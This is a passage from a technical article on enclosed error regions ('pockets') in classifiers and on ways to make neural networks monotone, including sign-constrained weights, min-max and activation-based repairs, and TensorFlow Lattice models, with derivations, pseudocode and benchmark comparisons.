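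The networks with random weights served as a comparison. An untrained network predicts the same class for almost every image, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average output over the test images from that class's output. This produced a range of predicted classes, but it also changed the classifier, so training alone may not explain the difference in results. An unresolved loop does not prove that there is a hole, since a longer search might have filled the loop.

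They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. The method left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, it missed the hole and accepted the loop. Trained classifiers could therefore have holes too small for the method to detect. In a denser check of two accepted surfaces, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that the method had accepted because the patches were small. The check does not show whether these points lie in enclosed regions or in thin protrusions from other classes.

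### Why filled loops do not exclude pockets

Even a perfect version of this test could miss a pocket. In the planted two-feature classifier, no surface of negative predictions can fill a loop around the false positives, because the surface would have to stay in the plane and cross the pocket. If there is a third feature and the pocket is a small ball, the surface can pass over the ball and fill the loop without touching a false positive. The test would then miss the ball, even though negative predictions enclose it on all sides.

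The same is true in any higher dimension, including the 150,528 dimensions of the ImageNet inputs. A loop can always slide around an enclosed ball. Detecting the ball this way would require a closed surface that surrounds it in every direction, and in n dimensions such a surface has n − 1 dimensions.

Unlike a pocket, the hole in the artificial test was round in only two dimensions and extended without limit in the other 3,070, so any surface filling a loop around it had to cross the hole. The test shows that the method can detect a long tunnel through a predicted class, but not that it can detect a ball-shaped pocket. The step that moves wrongly labelled corners would help the surface avoid such a pocket, and the method would then record the loop as filled.

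A pocket does, however, add a separate piece to the region of the class that the network wrongly predicts there. The path experiment can provide evidence about whether such pieces exist because it searches for a connection from an error to ordinary examples of that class.

### Error rate and distance to the nearest error

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in many dimensions, even one broad error region can be close to almost every input. A classifier with such a region can therefore seem to have many pockets. The paper uses the same task as *Adversarial Spheres*, separating two concentric spheres.

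Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a classifier misclassifies, and let d be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In n dimensions, and for small μ, d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

Of all the sets that cover a given fraction of a sphere, a single round cap is known to have the largest average distance from the sphere's points, so it is enough to derive the distance for a cap. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost all points lie close to the equator. A cap that covers a fraction μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, which is also roughly its distance from a typical point.

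In 500 dimensions, the maximum average distance is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million. Reducing errors 10,000-fold roughly doubles the distance. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for that rate. This is some evidence against many scattered islands of error. If 100 small caps in random directions produced the same 1% error rate, the average distance would be only about 0.05, by direct calculation.

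One of the three architectures cannot have pockets, because all its error regions are open. It squares weighted sums of the inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. It predicts the inner sphere for points inside the ellipsoid and the outer sphere for points outside. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified if it lies outside the ellipsoid, and a straight line outward from it stays outside the ellipsoid until it reaches the outer sphere, where the prediction is correct. Similarly, a straight line inward from a misclassified point on the outer sphere stays inside the ellipsoid until it reaches the inner sphere, where the prediction is also correct.

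When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet the ellipsoid was the wrong size along 325 of its 500 axes, and they estimated the network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Random testing would almost never find these errors, although none of them is in a pocket.

The bound explains much less about real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, much smaller than its error rate required. Scattered pockets could produce this result, but so could thin open regions that pass near many images.

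### The missing before-and-after count

Literature searches found no study that counts or measures pockets in a classifier with and without a monotonicity constraint. The closest theoretical work is the proof by Wang and colleagues about networks without negative weights. They also show that a network with three hidden units can produce a class with two separate regions if just one output weight is negative. But they did not compare the errors of networks trained with and without the constraint.

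The closest measurement comes from *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They drew straight lines between random pairs of training images and counted the separate stretches where the predicted label stayed constant. Across three network architectures, with varying learning rates, batch sizes and penalties on large weights, networks with fewer stretches had a smaller gap between training and test error. The correlation was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 overall.

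None of these networks was monotone. The count does not distinguish correct predictions from errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a slice can split one connected region into several. A high count could therefore come from pockets, open error regions or a complicated true boundary.

Their method could be adapted to monotone classifiers. A binary classifier with an exactly monotone score changes its prediction at most once, from negative to positive, along a line on which the monotone features only rise and the free features stay fixed. A second change would violate monotonicity. Lines between random training examples would be less useful because some features usually rise while others fall, and even a monotone classifier may then change its prediction many times.

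An exactly monotone classifier is already known to have no pockets. An experiment would have to measure how many the unconstrained classifier had, and whether the constraint corrected those errors or extended them to the true boundary. For a soft constraint, the experiment would have to count pockets both before and after applying it.

With two or three features, a researcher could label a fine grid, mark the errors and count the enclosed groups. The grid would be too large for many features, so homology, a mathematical method for counting separate pieces and holes, works from sampled points instead. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* gives an example in which outliers in the training data create odd protrusions from two decision regions. Homology misses these protrusions, though it detects a separate piece of a third region. If a constraint turned a pocket into a protrusion,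 the count of separate pieces would therefore fall by one even if the misclassified area had grown.

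## Sign-constrained weights in Keras, PyTorch and MATLAB

The oldest way to make a neural network exactly monotone, which rules out pockets, is to restrict the signs of its weights. This takes a few lines of code in Keras or PyTorch. The plain version either represents too few functions or trains badly, and researchers have been working to fix these problems since the 1990s.

### Why non-negative weights suffice

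Suppose a layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), with weights W, biases b and activation function σ. Take two inputs x and x′, with every feature at least as large in x′ as in x. If W has no negative entries, each weighted sum for x′ is at least as large as the same sum for x. If σ never decreases, the layer's outputs keep that order. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's output f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(x′). The biases can have either sign because they add the same amount for both inputs. In *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, Bahmani (2026) proves monotonicity this way for networks that model how soft biological tissue responds to strain.

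ReLU and the sigmoid satisfy the condition on σ, but two popular activations, GELU and SiLU, do not. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its value falls from about −0.05 at z = −2 to about −0.17 at z = −0.75, so a network that uses it can violate monotonicity even with non-negative weights. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training, also needs a non-negative scale to preserve monotonicity.

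Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For example, the function −ReLU(5 − x) has a negative weight on each side of the activation, but it never decreases as x increases because the two negative signs cancel.

### The McMaster classifier

*The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network Training*, a McMaster University working paper by Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang, uses a rule that allows some negative weights. Later papers, such as *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), usually trace the stricter non-negative rule to a 1993 journal article by the same two researchers. Archer and Wang wanted to classify cases such as loan applicants, for whom more income should never lower the score. They found that networks trained on small samples produced unpredictable boundaries.

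Their network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a threshold of 0.5. Feature j affects the score through each hidden unit i, and the size of that effect is proportional to

wᵢⱼ · vᵢ · (slope of the sigmoid at unit i),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from the feature to the unit and vᵢ is the weight from the unit to the output. The score is monotone in feature j if these effects never add up to a negative number. Archer and Wang check the worst case. They multiply each negative product wᵢⱼvᵢ by 0.25, the steepest slope a sigmoid can have, and each positive product by the smallest slope that its unit can reach when every feature lies between 0 and 1. If the total is not negative, the network is monotone.

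Training starts from weights between 0 and 1, so the network is initially monotone. When a training step would break the constraint, the algorithm takes a smaller step. This is closer to certification than to monotonicity by construction, because the algorithm repeatedly checks weights that could in principle violate the constraint.

Archer and Wang describe their test as necessary as well as sufficient, but some monotone networks fail it. For example, if two hidden units both compute σ(4x) and have output weights 2 and −1, their weighted sum is σ(4x), which always increases with x. The test adds the worst case for each unit, which is −4 × 0.25 = −1 for the negative unit and 8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.14 for the positive one. The total is negative, so the network fails, even though the two worst cases occur at different values of x. Still, every network that passes the test is monotone.

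They tried the method on 40 simulated points with a wavy true boundary. Their network classified 90% of the points correctly and a linear classifier 82.5%, while an ordinary network had not converged after 65,000 passes through the data. They also used survey data on 252 people who had seen a television commercial for a brand of tyre, 78 of whom then chose that brand. They trained on half of the people at a time and report an overall accuracy of 76.6% for their network and 71.3% for the linear classifier, but these figures include the people used for training. By their own counts, on the held-out halves, the network was right for 188 people (74.6%) and the linear classifier for 182 (72.2%). Predicting that nobody would choose the brand would have been right for 69.0%.

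The tyre experiment had no unconstrained network for comparison. Archer and Wang also removed some training examples that a linear classifier placed far on the wrong side of its boundary, treating them as chance observations. An unconstrained network might fit such an example by creating a pocket around it. Either deleting these examples or imposing monotonicity could prevent that, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

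Their paper also suggests that a feature whose effect changes direction can be split in two at the turning point. Body temperature could become "degrees above 37" and "degrees below 37", each of which may only raise the estimated risk. After such a split, monotonicity no longer rules out every pocket. Suppose all patients with a certain blood result are truly at high risk, and the classifier wrongly predicts low risk for those between 36 and 38 degrees. The classifier is monotone in both new features, yet its predictions are correct on either side of the error. Lowering "degrees above 37" can only bring the temperature down to 37, which is the edge of the new feature's range but the middle of the temperature scale.

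### Clipping and reparameterization

Modern toolkits offer two main ways to keep weights non-negative. One is to take an ordinary training step and then replace every negative weight with zero:

```
for each batch:
    W ← W − learning_rate × gradient of the loss with respect to W
    W ← max(W, 0)                 # entry by entry
```

Keras' *Layer weight constraints* describes how to keep a layer's weights non-negative. When the layer's `kernel_constraint` argument is set to the built-in `NonNeg` option, Keras sets negative weights to zero after each gradient update. The page describes this behaviour for the standard training routine, `fit()`, so anyone who writes their own training loop should check that it applies the constraint too.

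In the made-up GPA classifier introduced at the start, clipping replaces the one negative weight, −2, with zero. The score then always rises with g and stays above the threshold from g = 2.2 onwards. This removes the pocket between 3.2 and 3.8 but not the open error region between 2.0 and 2.2.

The other route trains an unrestricted matrix V and computes the weights from it with a function that is never negative:

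```
for each batch:
    W ← softplus(V)               # or V squared, or |V|
    compute the loss using W
    V ← V − learning_rate × gradient of the loss with respect to V
```

Softplus is log(1 + eᵛ), a smooth version of ReLU. In PyTorch, the user writes the transformation as a small module and attaches it to a layer's weight, as the *Parametrizations Tutorial* shows. The layer then uses the transformed weight, while the optimizer updates the original one using gradients computed through the transformation, according to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.register_parametrization*. Bahmani squares the weights, and *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (2025) takes their absolute value.

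All these options give the same guarantee, but they affect training differently. By the chain rule, the gradient for V is the gradient for W multiplied by the slope of the transformation. For a weight of 0.01, that slope is about 0.01 with softplus, 0.2 with squaring and ±1 with the absolute value. A small weight therefore moves slowly under softplus, and it never reaches exactly zero. Under squaring, a weight that reaches zero stays there because the slope is zero. Clipping lets a weight leave zero as soon as a gradient step would increase it, but if training starts from the usual mixture of positive and negative weights, the first clip sets about half of them to zero.

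MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* presents a MATLAB code repository whose function `buildConstrainedNetwork` builds monotone, convex or slope-limited networks. To build a monotone network, the user passes the option `"fully-monotonic"`, the layer sizes and the desired trend. The published example uses the fullsort activation and a `ResidualScaling` setting, which balances monotone growth against smoothness. These choices appear to match the bounded-slope design of Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, which, unlike sign-constrained designs, allows individual weights to be negative. The repository's longer example predicts the remaining useful life of turbo engines, and MathWorks reports that the monotone network did better than a convolutional network on one test engine. One engine is too few to judge the method by, and the task is not classification.

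### Leaving some features free

For partial monotonicity, only the first layer has to treat the two kinds of feature differently. Let x hold the monotone features and z the free ones:

```
h1    ← σ( softplus(A)·x + B·z + b )     # B may have any sign
h2    ← σ( softplus(C)·h1 + c )
score ← softplus(D)·h2 + d
```

With z fixed, B·z is constant, so the layer-by-layer proof still applies to x. The later weights must stay non-negative because every hidden unit can depend on x. If a hidden unit computes ReLU(x + z) and the next weight is −1, the score falls as x rises, even if the modeller meant that weight only for z.

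Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, set the first layer's constraints with a list of one entry per feature: 1 for a feature that may only raise the score, −1 for one that may only lower it, and 0 for a free feature. They also describe a version in which the free features first pass through a network of any kind, and its outputs then enter the constrained layers along with the monotone features. Researchers have also used sign constraints inside larger models, including in selected layers of a transformer language model.

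Their description allows a classifier to end in a softmax, which turns one output per class into probabilities. As with the logits earlier, the predicted class may not be monotone even if every output is. A binary classifier avoids this problem by using a single output.

Non-negative later layers do not, in principle, limit how the score can depend on z if each free feature z is replaced with the pair (z, −z). Monotonicity constrains the scores of two pairs only when one pair is at least as high as the other in both entries. This requires z′ ≥ z and −z′ ≥ −z, which are both true only if z′ = z. Monotonicity therefore places no condition on the scores of different pairs, and any function of z is a monotone function of the pair.

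A monotone network must be monotone at every pair (u, v), including those that do not have the form (z, −z). Any function g(z) can be extended to all pairs by letting F(u, v) be the largest value of g over all z with z ≤ u and −z ≤ v. Where no z meets both conditions, F can take the lowest value of g. Raising u or v only adds allowed values of z, so F never falls. At (z, −z), the only allowed value is z itself, so F equals g(z). For example, min(z, 1 − z) rises to a peak at 0.5 and then falls, but when written as min(u, 1 + v), it never falls as u or v rises.

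The first layer above already does this, because a weight of −3 on z is the same as a weight of 3 on −z. Unrestricted weights on z are therefore equivalent to non-negative weights on the pair (z, −z). So an architecture that can approximate every continuous monotone function can also approximate every continuous partially monotone function.

The same trick appears in hardware. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) studies analog circuits that can compute only monotone functions of their input voltages. It describes earlier circuits that avoid this limit by doubling the number of input nodes and inverting the voltages on one set.

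This freedom also allows errors enclosed in the free features to remain. The earlier score h has false positives in a narrow age range but is monotone in the test result, so a sufficiently flexible sign-constrained network can approximate it as closely as desired.

A modeller can cancel a constraint by accident. Suppose every applicant has 12 monthly payments on record, and the dataset lists both missed and on-time payments. The two counts always add up to 12, so no two real applicants differ in missed payments alone. If the network is constrained to be monotone in missed payments but not in on-time payments, the constraint holds exactly, but it applies only to comparisons that involve an impossible record. Among real applicants, the score can rise and fall with missed payments in any pattern. Removing the on-time count restores the constraint, as does making the score monotone in both counts,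 in opposite directions.

### Why ReLU gives only convex scores

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With one feature, this means the slope never decreases. ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Applying ReLU to a convex function also gives a convex function, because ReLU is convex and never decreases. A network with ReLU activations and non-negative weights after the first layer can therefore compute only convex scores, however many units it has.

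Runje and Shankaranarayana show the effect on the function x³ between −1 and 1, whose slope falls until x = 0 and then rises. A constrained ReLU network with one hidden layer fits the left half badly, and going from 2 to 32 hidden units hardly helps.

The limit does no harm to a classifier with a single feature, because a monotone prediction is then just a cutoff. With two features, it can exclude ordinary rules. Suppose a school accepts applicants only if their grades and test result are both at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejects the applicants (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2) but accepts (0.6, 0.6), which lies halfway between them. A convex score at the midpoint cannot exceed the higher of the scores at the two endpoints, so a network that rejects both endpoints must also reject the midpoint.

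The score is also convex in the free features, such as age. If it rejects an applicant aged 45 and one aged 55 with equal test results, it also rejects everyone between those ages with that result. Unlike h, it therefore cannot have false positives enclosed in age. It can still have enclosed false negatives, because a convex score may dip below the threshold in the middle of the age range. It also misses any real group of positives between two rejected ages with the same test result. Changes that let the network represent such groups also allow enclosed false positives again.

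Sigmoid units avoid the limit because their slope rises and then falls. Runje and Shankaranarayana cite a 2010 proof that a network of sigmoid units with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of k features with at most k hidden layers. But such networks are hard to train. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a sigmoid's outputs are all positive, so with non-negative weights the sums in the next layer tend to be large. Sigmoids are almost flat at large inputs, so the gradients become very small. In networks with 128 units per layer, they measured an average gradient of 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. With ReLU, the gradients exploded instead, from 3.54 with four layers to 3,311 with ten.

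### Repairs

Joseph Sill's 1997 min-max network avoids the convexity limit without using sigmoids. It computes several groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the largest sum in each group, and outputs the smallest of those. The maximum or minimum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing, so the result is monotone. The admission rule above needs only two groups of one sum each, because the smaller of (grades − 0.4) and (test − 0.4) is non-negative exactly when both scores are at least 0.4.

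For each input, a single weighted sum determines the output, and only that sum's weights receive a gradient. In a network with 10 groups of 10 sums, each example trains only one of the 100 sums. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2023) argues that this is the main problem with the design, because large parts of the network never contribute and the rest fits the data too coarsely. It proposes replacing the maximum and minimum with smooth, monotone versions.

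Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ordinary layered network and divide each layer's units among three activations. With ReLU as the starting point, these are:

- max(0, z), which is ReLU itself;
- min(0, z), its reflection, whose slope never increases;
- z limited to the range from −1 to 1, which is flat at both ends.

None of the three activations ever decreases, so the monotonicity guarantee holds. The reflected activation alone can express the admission rule: min(0, grades − 0.4) + min(0, test − 0.4) is zero when grades and test are both at least 0.4, and negative otherwise. The layer's designers proved that it can approximate any continuous monotone function using only the activation that is flat at both ends. However, they found that networks made mostly of the other two activations trained more easily. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) restates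 the layer as a component for reasoning about cause and effect.

Sartor and colleagues prove that activations don't need to be flat at both ends. It is enough to alternate layers of ReLU, which is flat on the left, with layers of its reflection, min(0, z), which is flat on the right. This works because the two can be combined to approximate a step function. Applying ReLU to min(0, αz) + 1 gives 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z ≤ −1/α, so the result is close to a step when α is large.

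Their theorem states that three hidden layers with alternating activations can match any monotone function at any finite set of points, as closely as desired. The proof builds the network one layer at a time:

1. For two points with different target scores, the higher-scoring point must exceed the other in at least one feature. A unit in the first layer can therefore separate them with a flat boundary and non-negative weights.
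2. Units in the second layer combine these boundaries into regions, each of which contains one chosen point and no point with a higher target.
3. Units in the third layer combine the regions so that each unit switches on for exactly those points whose target is at least a given value.
4. The output layer adds up the steps between successive targets, all of which are non-negative.

A ReLU network whose weights are all zero or negative is monotone if it has an even number of layers, because the sign reversals cancel in pairs. Reversing the signs on both sides of a ReLU has the same effect as replacing it with its reflection, so a four-layer network of this kind automatically alternates between the two activations. By the theorem, it can approximate any continuous monotone function, while the same network with non-negative weights is limited to convex ones.

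For practical use, Sartor and colleagues remove the sign constraint altogether. They split each weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and compute

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

The first term never falls as x rises, because W⁺ is non-negative and σ is non-decreasing. In the second term, σ(−x) never rises as x rises, and multiplying it by negative weights reverses its direction, so this term never falls either. Every setting of the weights therefore gives a monotone function, with no need to clip or transform them, and the sign of each weight determines which of the two activations applies to it. In the gradient measurements above, this design averaged 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten, a much narrower range than constrained ReLU. The theory requires an activation that levels off on at least one side, so it does not cover leaky ReLU.

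The most recent design, the Max-Monotone Network of *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, builds on Sill's. It passes the maximum of each group through its own small monotone network, which has one input and non-negative weights, before taking the minimum over groups. An additional branch starts from the largest input feature. The paper proves that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a box. Only one branch determines the output at a given input, so Sill's training problem could recur. The design is intended for proving that physical systems such as traffic and power networks never enter an unsafe state. The experiments include a system with 13,659 variables, but they do not show how well the design would classify data.

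### Accuracy on shared datasets

Runje and Shankaranarayana reported in 2023 that their three activations matched or beat earlier monotone methods on five datasets, often with far fewer parameters. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, their network had 2,317 parameters and reached 69.2% accuracy, while a plain network with non-negative weights had 23,112 parameters and reached 67.3%. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the best five results, which makes the method look better than it typically performs.

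Sartor and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with newer methods and a plain non-negative network that uses sigmoid units. Some of their results are below. Lower is better for the last two datasets, which involve predicting a number.

| Dataset | Monotone features | Measure | Plain sigmoid | Min-max | Three activations | Sign switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 of 13 | Accuracy | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
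| Loan default | 5 of 28 | Accuracy | 65.2% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| Heart disease | 2 of 13 | Accuracy | 89% | 75% | 89% | 94% |
| Car fuel economy | 3 of 7 | Mean squared error | 10.31 | 10.14 | 8.37 | 7.34 |
| Blog comments | 8 of 280 | Root mean squared error | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.154 | 0.149 |

The plain network's accuracy on COMPAS is two percentage points higher than in the 2023 comparison, which removes the advantage that the three activations had there. Differences in set-up or tuning may explain the increase. On COMPAS and loan default, the best repair is only 0.2 points ahead of the plain network. The gains are larger on heart disease and fuel economy, so the repairs can help, but sigmoid units with non-negative weights remain a reasonable starting point for a small classifier.

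For most of these datasets, the network of Sartor and colleagues had three unconstrained layers for the free features and three monotone layers. Much of its flexibility may therefore come from the unconstrained layers, which can still produce misclassified pockets. Neither comparison includes an unconstrained neural network, so the figures can be used to rank monotone methods but not to tell whether the constraint itself raised or lowered accuracy.

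## TensorFlow Lattice

TensorFlow Lattice is an open-source library from Google that builds models largely from tables of values instead of weights, so monotonicity reduces to comparisons between neighbouring entries. Narayan and Zhao recommend this approach over non-negative weights, which they say make deep networks inflexible.

### Calibrators

A calibrator is a piecewise-linear curve that rescales a single feature. The modeller fixes a list of input values, called keypoints, training sets the output at each one, and straight lines connect the resulting points. TensorFlow's overview of the library gives the example of recommending coffee shops by price (0 to 20 dollars) and distance (0 to 30 km). A calibrator turns each feature into a number between 0 and 1 for the next layer.

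The curve never falls if its output never falls from one keypoint to the next, so a calibrator with K keypoints needs K − 1 inequalities. A training step can break these inequalities. The algorithm then projects the outputs, replacing them with the closest list that satisfies the inequalities. For example, if a step leaves the outputs at 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the algorithm averages the two that are out of order, which gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

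*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) criticizes lattice models as rigid and says their interpolation produces step-like, unintuitive relationships. Narayan and Zhao acknowledge that piecewise-linear curves can look choppy, but recommend adding keypoints until accuracy stops improving. They argue that this carries little risk of overfitting when the curve must be monotone.

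### A 2×2 lattice

A lattice is a table of scores at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, give an example with two features, u and v, and these corner values:

| | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multilinear interpolation weights each corner by how close the input is to it along every feature:

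f(u, v) = 0·(1 − u)(1 − v) + 1·u(1 − v) + 0.4·(1 − u)v + 0.4·uv = u(1 − v) + 0.4v.

At the centre, all four weights are 0.25 and the score is 0.45.

The slope in u is 1 − v, which is never negative, so the score is monotone in u. This slope is a weighted average of the score's increase along the bottom row of the table, which is 1, and its increase along the top row, which is 0. The slope in v is 0.4 − u, which is positive when u is below 0.4 and negative when u is above 0.4, so the score is not monotone in v. This is acceptable if v is a free feature.

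With more features, the slope along a feature is still a weighted average of the differences between corners that differ only in that feature. Gupta and colleagues prove that a lattice is monotone in a feature exactly when none of these differences is negative. Requiring this therefore excludes no monotone lattice, whereas requiring non-negative weights excludes some monotone networks. A single trained lattice is also easy to check, because comparing neighbouring entries shows whether it is monotone for every input.

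If a calibrator feeds the lattice, both need the monotonicity constraint. A lattice that is monotone in u does not guarantee a monotone score if the calibrator for u can decrease.

### Keeping the inequalities during training

When only u is monotone in a 2×2 lattice, each row has its own inequality, and projection sets both values in any out-of-order pair to their average. When both features are monotone, the inequalities share corners and affect one another.

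Suppose a training step leaves 0.6 at the corner (0, 0), 0.4 at (1, 0), 0.2 at (0, 1) and 0.9 at (1, 1). The first value should be the lowest, but it exceeds two of the others. Averaging it with the value at (1, 0) sets both to 0.5. Averaging the new value at (0, 0) with the one at (0, 1) then sets both to 0.35. The inequalities now hold, but the solution closest to the original values sets all three of these corners to 0.4.

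The library uses Dykstra's algorithm, which stores the change it made for each group of inequalities and undoes it before handling that group again. In the example, a second pass gives 0.3875, 0.425 and 0.3875 for the three corners, and the values approach 0.4 with further passes.

According to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_lib.project_by_dykstra*, a finite number of passes leaves small violations of monotonicity, and even a small dip can enclose an error. By default, TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_layer.LatticeConstraints* runs a single pass and enforces strict monotonicity. TensorFlow's reference page describes a separate function, `finalize_constraints`, that approximately projects the values so that they satisfy every constraint strictly. The resulting values are exactly monotonic, but they may not be the closest such values to the old ones. Anyone who changes these settings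 should compare the entries of the final table to check for violations.

### Deep lattice networks

You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, stacked these parts into deeper models. Their main classification design has six layers:

1. Calibrators rescale the features.
2. A linear layer mixes them, using one weight matrix for the monotone features and another for the free ones. Only the first matrix has to be non-negative.
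3. More calibrators rescale the mixtures.
4. A group of small lattices combines them, with a few inputs to each lattice.
5. Calibrators rescale the lattices' outputs.
6. A linear layer produces the score.

If any input to a lattice is monotone, every later layer must be monotone in that lattice's output. A free feature can still have any effect inside the lattice. Since each layer is monotone in its monotone inputs, the whole network is too.

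You and colleagues compared this design with two other monotone models on three classification tasks. One was an earlier ensemble of small lattices, and the other was a version of Sill's min-max network. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Features (monotone) | Deep lattice network | Lattice ensemble | Min-max network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | 90 (4) | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% |
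| User intent | 49 (19) | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% |
| Usefulness of a result | 9 (9) | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% |

The last two tasks came from a large internet company. For user intent, the training data came from the United States and the test data from 20 other countries, so this comparison also tested how well the models transfer.

The deep network's lead over the lattice ensemble is small. On the usefulness task, it is about 10 of 7,919 test examples, which is well within chance variation, and the deep network used about eight times as many parameters. You et al. also tested a ReLU network with non-negative weights on this task, and it reached 62.88%. This was a weak baseline because such a network can represent only convex scores. Every model in the experiments was monotone, so the results do not show whether the constraint helped or hurt accuracy.

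### The cost of a full table

A lattice with two grid values per feature has 2ᴰ corners for D features, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. With three grid values per feature, 20 features need about 3.5 billion corners. If all D features are monotone and each has two grid values, the lattice must also satisfy D·2ᴰ⁻¹ inequalities, which is 524,288 for 16 features.

Gupta and colleagues compute scores faster by using simplex interpolation, which uses only D + 1 of the surrounding corners but does not shrink the table. They report about 2 microseconds per score for a lattice with 20 features on a standard processor.

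In *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, Canini, Cotter and colleagues (2016) avoid the large table by combining many small lattices, each of which uses only a few features. Seventy lattices with five inputs each, as in the deep network for the income task, have only 2,240 corners in total. But features that never share a lattice cannot interact freely, so the choice of groups matters. The library can group features at random or first train a model to estimate which pairs interact. In a deep lattice network, the linear layer instead learns mixtures of features to use as inputs to the lattices.

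*Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice* (Morioka, Louidor Ilan and Bakst, 2021) describes a compressed table whose storage and computation grow only linearly with the number of features.

### The Hierarchical Lattice Layer

*Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks* (Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki, 2022) removes both the projection and the large table. Its layer builds a grid for the monotone features only. An ordinary neural network takes the free features and a grid corner, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1 that determines the score at that corner.

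Suppose there is one monotone feature with three grid values, and that for some setting of the free features, the network outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. Each number is the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that the score climbs at that corner:

- The first score is 0.2.
- The second is 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6.
- The third is 0.6 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.7.

No value of g between 0 and 1 can make the score fall. With several monotone features, each corner starts from the highest score among the neighbouring corners just below it. The layer is therefore monotone by construction, and ordinary gradient descent can train it. The standard lattice can hold any values in its table, so it needs projection to stay monotone.

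The new layer needs much less memory than a full lattice when few features are monotone. A dataset of blog comments had 276 features after encoding, three of them monotone. With five grid values per feature, the new layer needs a grid of 125 corners, while a full lattice would need 5²⁷⁶. Even the library's ensemble of small lattices ran out of memory at this setting on a machine with 64 GB.

However, the new layer requires more computation at each corner. According to Yanagisawa and colleagues' analysis, computing one score requires running the neural network at every corner of the grid. Their abalone dataset has four monotone features, so with five grid values per feature, each input would require 625 runs. The method therefore suits problems with many free features and only a few monotone ones.

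The layer's mean squared error on 12 public datasets was comparable to that of an unconstrained neural network. It was also comparable to that of a full lattice on the six smaller datasets and to that of the ensemble on the six larger ones. Every task was treated as regression, even those with yes-or-no labels, so there are no classification accuracies to compare with the earlier ones.

These experiments, unlike those with deep lattice networks, included an unconstrained network, but the choice of monotone features favoured the constraint. For datasets they knew little about, Yanagisawa and colleagues looked for features whose estimated influence in an unconstrained network rose or fell steadily. A constraint that mostly matches what an ordinary network has learned is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, and may have few violations to correct.

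### Present state of the library

The latest release appears to be version 2.1.1, which Safety CLI's *Tensorflow-lattice* dates to 30 July 2024. Anaconda's *tensorflow-lattice* still listed it as the newest version in 2026. According to TensorFlow's *Releases*, it contained only bug fixes. Version 2.1.0, from March 2024, switched the library to `tf_keras`, a package that preserves the Keras 2 interface, because newer versions of TensorFlow use Keras 3 by default. A team whose other models use Keras 3 should check that the library works with them before adopting it.

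TensorFlow Lattice has not had a new version in two years, which suggests little active development, though the method is still in use. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) builds on deep lattice networks for forecasting. PyTorch users can use PyTorch Lattice, a separate library with a similar lattice layer, or IBM's implementation of the Hierarchical Lattice Layer, documented in *pmlayer.torch.layers.HLattice*.

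### When a lattice can contain a pocket

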